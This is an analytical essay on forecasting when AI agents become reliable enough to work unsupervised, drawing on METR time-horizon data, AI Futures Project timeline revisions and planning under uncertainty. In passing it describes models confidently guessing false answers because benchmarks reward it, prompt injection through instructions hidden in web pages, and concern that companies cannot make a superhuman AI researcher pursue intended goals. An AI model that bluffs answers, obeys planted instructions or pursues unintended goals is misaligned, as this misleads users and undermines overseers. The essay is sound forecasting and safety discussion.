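To apply the model to reliability, we have to decide what counts as past effort. Mercor's 2025 revenue works out at about $360 million. 茄子 reports that its revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026 and that the company expected $2.8 billion a year by December, which implies about $1.8 billion for 2026 as a whole. If we use Mercor's revenue as a guide to all effort on reliability and ignore everything before 2025, cumulative effort grew sixfold in 2026. With a thousandfold range, the model gives a 26% chance of success during the year.

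If effort instead grows like OpenAI's spending on research computing, which Barber and Denain expected to roughly double in 2026, the chance of success is lower, at 10%. This assumes that the spending also doubled every year before that, so the amount for 2026 would about equal that of all earlier years combined and total effort would double. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because much of that computing had little to do with reliability and Mercor's figures leave out everything developers do themselves.

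In this model, each of the two arguments from spending is also partly right. Suppose effort grows 32-fold and the problem is still unsolved. The problem now looks harder because the easier possibilities have been ruled out, and reaching even odds of success takes a total of about 179 times the original effort, up from 32 times. But getting from 32 to 179 takes only two and a half doublings, compared with five at the start, and the chance of success from the next doubling has risen from 10% to 20%.

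That last result depends on having a firm upper bound. Cotton-Barratt also discusses the Pareto distribution, which has no upper bound and gives each doubling the same chance of success. If that chance is 10%, five doublings give a 41% chance overall. He notes that both versions are too optimistic if the problem might have no solution. If there is a one in five chance of that, the initial 10% falls to 8%.

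These formulas are for people who know almost nothing about a problem, so anyone who knows more should use that knowledge. For example, someone who knows that manufacturing and distributing a vaccine will cost billions can tell that doubling the budget from $1 million to $2 million will achieve very little. Cotton-Barratt also describes problems that people already know how to solve by slow, repetitive work, without knowing whether there is a quicker way. There is then a good chance that solving the problem will cost as much as the slow method.

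Reliability may be a problem of this kind, with training skills one at a time as the slow method. If there are 10,000 skills worth training and each costs $1 million, training them all would cost $10 billion, which the industry could pay within a few years. If 10,000 companies each need their own version of every skill, as Patel's story about the biologist suggests, the total would be $100 trillion, and the industry would need a faster method to make AI reliable. These numbers are invented, but estimating the real ones would help a forecaster more than knowing the total spent on AI.

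### Has targeted effort worked?

The clearest example of a reliability problem with a known cause is hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces it to two stages of development. When a model first learns from text, it will sometimes produce false statements if it can't distinguish them from true ones. These errors then persist because most tests reward guessing.

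Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right should guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. If the test deducted nine points for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the model's average score only when it had more than a 90% chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the leading benchmarks score answers. They don't think adding more hallucination tests would be enough, because developers compete on leaderboards dominated by the existing benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, a programming test. It adds that the people who rate models'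 answers during training often prefer confident ones.

The problem was still there more than a year later. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was some evidence that an answer was wrong. But if someone picked one wrong and one right answer at random and guessed that the more hedged one was wrong, they would be right only about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. When a question left out information the models needed and they tried to answer anyway, they stated an assumption or pointed out the gap in only 27 of 471 cases.

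Confident guessing isn't necessarily hard to fix technically. Changing a scoring rule takes little work, but a developer whose model answers "I don't know" will fall on any leaderboard that keeps the old rule. A problem can last a long time because nobody wants to be the first to change. If the same were true of reliability in general, the lack of success so far would be weaker evidence of difficulty. Changing the 0.3 in the earlier example to 0.7 raises the chance of an early solution from 27% to 47%. But spending more money wouldn't solve a problem of this kind.

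Developers have made faster progress where customers notice failures immediately. Amodei recalled that success on OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, rose from about 15% to 65–70% in the 15 months after Anthropic first released computer use. Failures fell by a factor of about 2.5, or 0.4 of a nine. He said that computer use still "has to pass a point of reliability" before companies can use it widely. So this is evidence that effort brings early gains, but it doesn't tell us whether effort will bring the later nines.

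In the Princeton study, models' average confidence moved closer to their success rate, while their consistency scores barely rose. This may be because calibration is easier to improve. A developer can compare a model's stated confidence with its results on thousands of tasks and correct the average difference, but making every run succeed requires fixing whatever made some fail. If that is the reason, targeted effort may work best on the parts of reliability that are easiest to measure. However, the consistency score can stay flat while failures fall steeply, and it isn't clear how much effort developers put into either problem.

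Developers can know that agents are unreliable without working on reliability. Rabanser and colleagues observe that researchers usually treat sensitivity to wording, random variation between runs and similar faults as separate oddities, not as parts of one problem. The effort aimed directly at reliability may therefore be smaller and more recent than headlines about AI spending suggest. That leaves more room for quick progress if developers make reliability a priority, but it also makes present spending a weak reason to expect such progress.

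### When more money doesn't buy more progress

Ten teams working at once rarely make progress ten times as fast as one. Developers keep their methods secret and often pay for the same work. Barber and Denain report that an environment costs four to five times as much if the buyer wants exclusive use of it, so several companies may each be paying a premium for nearly identical copies of the same spreadsheet program. Sellers also told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but that managing the experts and checking their work was the main obstacle to growth.

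The log-uniform model should therefore use effective effort, not dollars. If effective effort grows only with the square root of total spending, total spending has to quadruple for effective effort to double. Five doublings of effective effort, which gave a 50% chance of success in the earlier example, would then take about 1,000 times the original spending instead of 32 times.

Progress on most of a problem can also be a poor guide to when people will solve the rest. Cotton-Barratt warns that when researchers divide a question into parts, one part may contain nearly all the difficulty. Developers could make agents reliable at 9,000 of 10,000 skills and still be far from an agent that does a whole job alone, if the remaining skills all depend on noticing that a situation is unfamiliar.

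Such a part may need a new idea, and spending more on existing methods might not produce one. Sinha and colleagues found that making models larger didn't stop them from repeating their own earlier mistakes, but training them to reason did. Money can still pay for more people to look for ideas and run experiments, but nobody can predict how much finding the right one will cost.

People who follow the industry closely disagree widely about how long the next such idea will take. In December 2025, Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. Two months later, Amodei told him there was a good chance developers would solve it within one or two years.

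## How to combine the two readings in one forecast

A forecast that splits the difference between Patel and Amodei, with AI learning on the job in four or five years, will be wrong if either man is right.

Any forecast that mixes the two readings has the same problem. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to the last-obstacle reading, with reliability coming soon and a median wait of two years before AI crosses the threshold. The other 60% goes to the delay reading, with a median wait of ten years. Suppose also that the yearly chance of crossing is constant under each reading. The chance that AI still hasn't crossed the threshold after t years is then

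S(t) = 0.4 × 2^(−t/2) + 0.6 × 2^(−t/10).

The median wait in the combined forecast is 4.9 years, which lies between the medians of the two readings. AI has an 82% chance of crossing sooner than that under the first reading and a 71% chance of crossing later under the second. The mean wait is 9.8 years, twice the median, because a few very long waits raise it.

A single published date can mislead readers even when the forecasters have a whole range in mind. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

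The forecast above doesn't have two peaks, because it assumes a constant yearly risk under each reading. That makes the first year the most likely, since AI can cross the threshold in a later year only if it hasn't already done so. Peaks appear when that risk rises with time, perhaps because agents have to gain several nines of reliability first. If the risk grows with the square of the time elapsed and the medians stay the same, the most likely dates are about two and ten years away, and only 6% of the probability falls between years four and six.

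### What a forecaster learns by waiting

Each year that passes without AI crossing the threshold is evidence against the reading that expected it soon. With constant risks, the odds on the last-obstacle reading after t years are

odds = (0.4 / 0.6) × 2^(−t/2) / 2^(−t/10) = 0.67 × 2^(−0.4t).

The odds halve every two and a half years. After three years they are 0.29 to 1, a weight of about 22%. The median remaining wait has grown from 4.9 years to 6.9, so the forecast date is five years later than it was at the start. This shift follows from the original forecast, although critics might see it as changing the prediction to avoid being wrong.

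How fast the weight should fall depends on how the risk changes over time. The table compares constant risks, risks that rise with the square of elapsed time, and risks that fall with its square root. The medians are two and ten years in all three cases.

| Years without a crossing | Weight on the two-year reading, falling risk | Constant risk | Rising risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 38% |
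| 2 | 31% | 28% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 22% | 6% |
| 5 | 27% | 14% | Almost 0% |

A rising risk of the jump suits a forecaster who expects agents to improve steadily until they are good enough. One year without the jump should barely change this forecaster's view, but a third would nearly refute it. A falling risk suits someone who thinks present methods will either work soon or probably not work at all, and this person should change their mind slowly as years pass without the jump. Forecasters should write down which pattern they expect before the wait begins, because anyone who gives only a median can keep claiming that the jump is two years away.

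The forecaster also can't learn what caused the delay just by waiting. Suppose the 60% is made up of 35% for a long delay caused by unreliability and 25% for a long delay caused by something else, such as poor judgment, each with a median of ten years. After three quiet years, those weights rise to 45% and 32%, but their ratio stays the same. To tell the two causes apart, the forecaster has to look at how agents fail.

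### Building the forecast

The threshold has to be precise enough that people could later agree whether AI had crossed it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls for a sharper definition and for intermediate predictions that people could check before the deadline.

One precise threshold is a developer running its AI research for a month without anyone checking individual results. If agents do 1,000 eight-hour tasks in that month and the developer can tolerate ten bad results, the agents need 99% success on eight-hour tasks. If one bad result could ruin a large training run, they might need 99.9% or more.

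The forecaster should also estimate the probability of each other possible gap in agents' abilities, such as an inability to learn on the job, before giving any weight to the last-obstacle reading.

Each reading then needs its own dates. Extending METR's trend gave 99% success on eight-hour tasks between 2028 and the end of 2030. On the last-obstacle reading, AI would cross the threshold within about a year of that. Someone who holds the delay reading has to explain why the trend will slow and work out a date from that explanation. One possible reason is that each additional nine of reliability takes ten times the effort of the last.

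Before new evidence arrives, the forecaster should also write down how probable that evidence is under each reading. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 60% on the last-obstacle reading, and 15% on the delay reading, that the share of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks needing human help will fall below 10% by the end of 2027. If the share does fall below 10%, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the weight on the last-obstacle reading rises from 40% to 73%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.85, or 0.47, and the weight falls to 24%.

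The updated weights, averaged by their probabilities, should equal the original 40%. The forecaster gives a 33% chance that the share will fall below 10%, and 33% of 73% plus 67% of 24% is about 40%. Someone who finds that every possible result would raise the weight has made an arithmetic mistake or had already made up their mind.

The easiest mistake after that is to count the same evidence several times. If three independent observations each have a likelihood ratio of 3, the ratios multiply to 27 and raise a weight of 40% to 95%. If all three observations come from the same improvement in the same model, they may be worth little more than a single observation, which would raise the weight to only 67%. Evidence that went into the original weights shouldn't count again either.

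### How existing forecasts treat reliability

Forecasts of AI progress usually include reliability indirectly. The AI Futures Project, the group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that produced *AI 2027*, based its original dates partly on a method called "benchmarks and gaps". The method, described in the group's *Timelines Forecast*, first estimates when AI will reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time from there to a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

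A forecaster using this method has to know what the gaps are. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people have poor intuitions about what a task requires, so they discover new gaps once AI gets past the old ones. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, which gives the forecasting company FutureSearch's view, notes that every gap on the list also involves longer tasks. This suggests that a forecast could also overstate the delay by adding up the gaps one by one. If one cause, such as a high failure rate per hour, lies behind several gaps, fixing it would shorten all of them together.

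The group's next model used METR's time horizon to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo at first thought this would take an 80% time horizon of three years of human work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut that to one year, and his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

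Kokotajlo's requirement for a company with no engineers left is an agent that can do year-long tasks 80% of the time. This implicitly requires the agent to be very dependable on short tasks. A year is about 2,000 working hours, and on the three curves fitted earlier to Claude Mythos Preview, a T80 of that length implies a T99 of between 22 and 90 hours.

It is also a long way off on current trends. METR measured a T80 of 3 hours 6 minutes in May, and reaching one year from there would take 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, T80 would reach one year in June 2029 and three years about six months later. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median therefore relied on the doublings speeding up.

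In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group no longer wanted to rely on horizons alone because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, one participant suggested an upper limit, arguing that an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does only ten years of it, so an AI with 80% success on ten-year tasks would have to be superhuman.

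Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double. If uplift were 1.5 today, for example, three doublings of the 0.5 would bring uplift to 5. Forecasters don't have to model unreliability separately, because the time engineers spend checking and repairing an agent's work already reduces uplift. The weakness is that engineers mostly report the figure themselves.

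The original scenario had also been furthest from reality on uplift. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was at only 17% of its predicted level, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. We would expect that pattern if unreliability kept capable models from being very useful. However, AI companies' revenue, which also depends on usefulness, was at 80% of its predicted level and has since passed the prediction.

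The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked about reliability more directly. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports three groups' predictions of the longest T80 by the end of 2026, made when the record was 1.5 hours. The median prediction was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 3 for the public. Mythos Preview passed the public's figure in May and came within half an hour of the other two.

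The groups also predicted when T80 would reach eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes, so at recent rates T80 would reach it between late October 2026 and March 2027. Each doubling would have to take about 40 months for it to arrive at the end of 2030. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or METR's estimate for Mythos Preview may be too high. But it seems more likely that many hadn't thought through how close eight hours was.

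Even specialists have made this mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster at METR says that about a month after she made her predictions for software engineering in 2026, they felt much too conservative.

### The revisions of November 2026

Several forecasters brought their dates forward because METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Once it arrives, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The previous December, he was moving his dates for the group's main milestones later, towards "around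 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. If a faster model would have given it 20%, the likelihood ratio is at least 5, so a forecaster who had put a 40% weight on the faster model should raise it to at least 77%.

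That calculation depends on a speed-up that is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure for the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. A forecaster who thinks there is an even chance that the 1.7 is real should average the weight if it is real (77%) and the weight if it isn't (36%), which gives about 56%.

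People who had followed the news closely should have changed their forecasts even less in November. thezvi points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

The new forecast also rests on several methods that are less independent than they look. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's own figures on the share of its research that AI leads give late 2027, and employees' reports of their own speed-up give mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also kept only the runs of their August model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and these give a median of February 2027. Much of the data comes from one company, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on the group's overall view, so agreement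 among these methods is weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from different places.

Staff surveys need particular caution. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the company's models are improving only about twice as fast. Either the employees exaggerate, or progress depends heavily on things they can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run.

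METR's report is also less informative about reliability than about AI research. The speed-up has come mainly from AI assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarising METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The speed-up is reason to expect faster progress towards every threshold, but it isn't evidence that agents are dependable enough to work alone.

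The evidence bears even less on what comes after automated research. In the same post, the AI Futures group gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with longer timelines mostly doubt the step from automated AI research to that broader ability, for instance because AI would need data from other fields. METR didn't study that step, so a forecaster who shares the doubt could accept everything in the report, move the date for automated AI research years earlier, and barely change the date for automated accounting.

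### What to watch

Five indicators could help a forecaster tell the readings apart over the next few years.

| Indicator | If unreliability causes a long delay | If reliability comes soon and was the last obstacle | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| T99 compared with T50 | T99 lags behind | T99 catches up | Nobody can measure T99 well yet |
| Share of agent tasks that need human help | Falls slowly, then levels off | Falls to a few percent within a year or two | People give better agents harder tasks |
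| Human checking of finished work | Companies check most work for years | Companies stop checking one kind of work after another, within months | Competition may make them stop too early |
| Insurers' terms | High premiums, or no cover for unsupervised agents | Cheap cover for unsupervised agents | Insurers also fear many claims at once |
| Success on unfamiliar tasks | Stays far below success on familiar ones | Nearly matches it | "Unfamiliar" tasks may resemble the training data |

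The ratio of T99 to T50 is a plausible indicator but a poor one, because it is very sensitive to small errors in the measured T50 and T80. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a T80 of only 27 minutes, less than a tenth of its T50. The logistic curve through those two points has a T99 of about seven seconds, or 1/2,600 of T50. For Mythos Preview, the same calculation gave four minutes, or about 1/240 of T50. Reliability is very unlikely to have improved that abruptly in five months.

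A T90 far below T50 isn't always a bad sign either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, agents may succeed half the time at work that takes people years, but 90% of the time only at work that takes hours or days. If T50 is one working year and T90 is one working day, the ratio is 250 to 1, against 7 to 1 with a constant hazard rate. But Hamilton's curve for people gives about 160 to 1, so such agents would be more like people in this respect than today's agents are. A forecaster would learn more from T99 itself, measured on the same clean tasks every year.

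The share of agent work that needs human help has a similar flaw, which is easier to fix. An engineer who trusts an agent more will give it harder jobs, so the share may stay at half even as the agent greatly improves. If companies published the share for a fixed set of tasks, or at least broke it down by task length and type, a fall would be evidence that agents were improving.

Insurers have a strong reason to estimate reliability correctly, because they lose money when they get it wrong. If an uncaught failure costs $5,000, an insurer breaks even by charging $50 per document for an agent that is 99% reliable and $5 for one that is 99.9% reliable. A fall in premiums from $50 to $5 would therefore suggest that the agent's reliability had risen from 99% to 99.9%. Premiums would lag behind the improvement, since insurers want a record of claims first. The risk of shared errors could keep premiums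 high even for an agent that rarely fails.

Tests of unfamiliar work are still improvised. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who reviewed the year's evidence in July, lists the gap between tidy and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting human-level AI. He says the best attempts to measure it are odd experiments, including a simulated vending-machine business, a "village" of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The café is a better test of unfamiliar work than most benchmarks because nobody would train a model to run it. However, one café is a very small sample.

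*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, gives a longer list. The essayist describes a slow scenario, in which AI hasn't transformed the world by 2035, and a fast one, in which AI might be able to replace people in more than 95% of economic activity some time after 2028. Signs of the fast scenario include agents that people use for longer and longer tasks, adoption by people who aren't enthusiasts, and about one major breakthrough a year, preferably including a way for models to keep learning. In that scenario, the essayist expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

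The results are mixed. Programmers now give agents much longer tasks, and capital spending, also on the list, has kept growing, although it would probably be high on either reading. But AI still doesn't learn on the job, and most professionals outside programming gain only modestly, if Karpathy is right. By the essayist's own standard, these results lean towards the slow scenario for the economy as a whole, although AI research looks more like the fast one.

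The essay's slow scenario and METR's estimate for Anthropic both give a speedup of about two, but for different things. In the essay, AI speeds up the work of people looking for breakthroughs by "only a factor of two", whereas METR estimated the speedup in progress as a whole. Progress also depends on computing power, so doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done.

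The essay also lists resistance to "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to trick an agent that reads it. An agent can have the other kinds of reliability without this one. It might handle 99.9% of ordinary emails correctly and fail every time on the one an attacker designed for it. Companies that face attackers would have to keep checking its work long after ordinary failures stopped being a concern.

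### Acting on the forecast

A single date is a poor basis for a plan, as in the example of an accounting firm deciding whether to keep hiring trainees. The costs below are invented, in millions of dollars, and include both wasted training and staff shortages.

| Plan | AI can do the job in about 2 years | In about 10 years | Expected cost at 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop hiring now | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
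| Hire as usual | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Phase out trainees by year five | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Hire fewer and review every year | 1.5 | 1 | 1.2 |

The combined median is year five, but phasing out trainees by then is expensive on both readings. Hiring fewer people and reviewing the decision is never the cheapest plan in hindsight, but it has the lowest expected cost when the chance of early arrival is between about 29% and 77%. After three uneventful years the chance would be 22%, below that range, and the firm should go back to hiring as usual if the costs hadn't changed.

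Governments and AI developers have to allow for preparations that take years. Suppose it takes three years to train inspectors and set up a regulator. In the original forecast, with constant risks, AI has a 37% chance of crossing the threshold before the regulator is ready even if work begins today, and a 45% chance if it begins a year from now. A planner who looks only at the five-year median will miss this risk and think there are two years to spare.

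Better measurement is useful on either reading. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast automated AI research, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. It recommends collecting indicators systematically and suggests that policymakers could make them more visible. If AI stays unreliable for a decade, the same indicators would help hospitals and banks decide which agents to trust.

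Secure systems, ways to undo an agent's mistakes, and staff who can still do the work themselves are also useful in both cases. They make unreliable agents safer to use during a long delay, and after a rapid jump they limit the damage while people are still working out what the new agents can do.

Wrongly expecting a long delay could do great harm, because safeguards might not be ready when they are needed. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies aren't on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals they intend, and want an industry-wide pause or at least a much slower pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government, though the article calls such a short timeline an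 outlier even among people who worry about AI.

Mistaken confidence in a rapid jump can also do harm. Firms would lose skills that take years to rebuild, and young people might leave professions where they were still needed. A government that passed emergency rules for 2027 might find it harder to persuade people in 2032. These losses are usually easier to repair than a catastrophe, so even a forecaster who thinks the delay reading more likely can reasonably spend more on preparing for the jump. But this argument can't justify every precaution against every small risk, because then the forecaster's probabilities would no longer matter.

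thezvi applies the same test in both directions. A plan that needs more time than 2027 allows is a bad plan, and so is one that assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

People can also save money by deciding in advance what to do if an indicator reaches a certain level. Anthropic's risk thresholds work roughly like this, and they show how much depends on noticing in time that a level has been reached. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, nearly four months later. If the median wait really is two years, that delay used up about a sixth of the time available to respond. Mother Jones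 notes that outside reviewers still get access only at a company's discretion, although Anthropic has promised six METR staff access much like an employee's.
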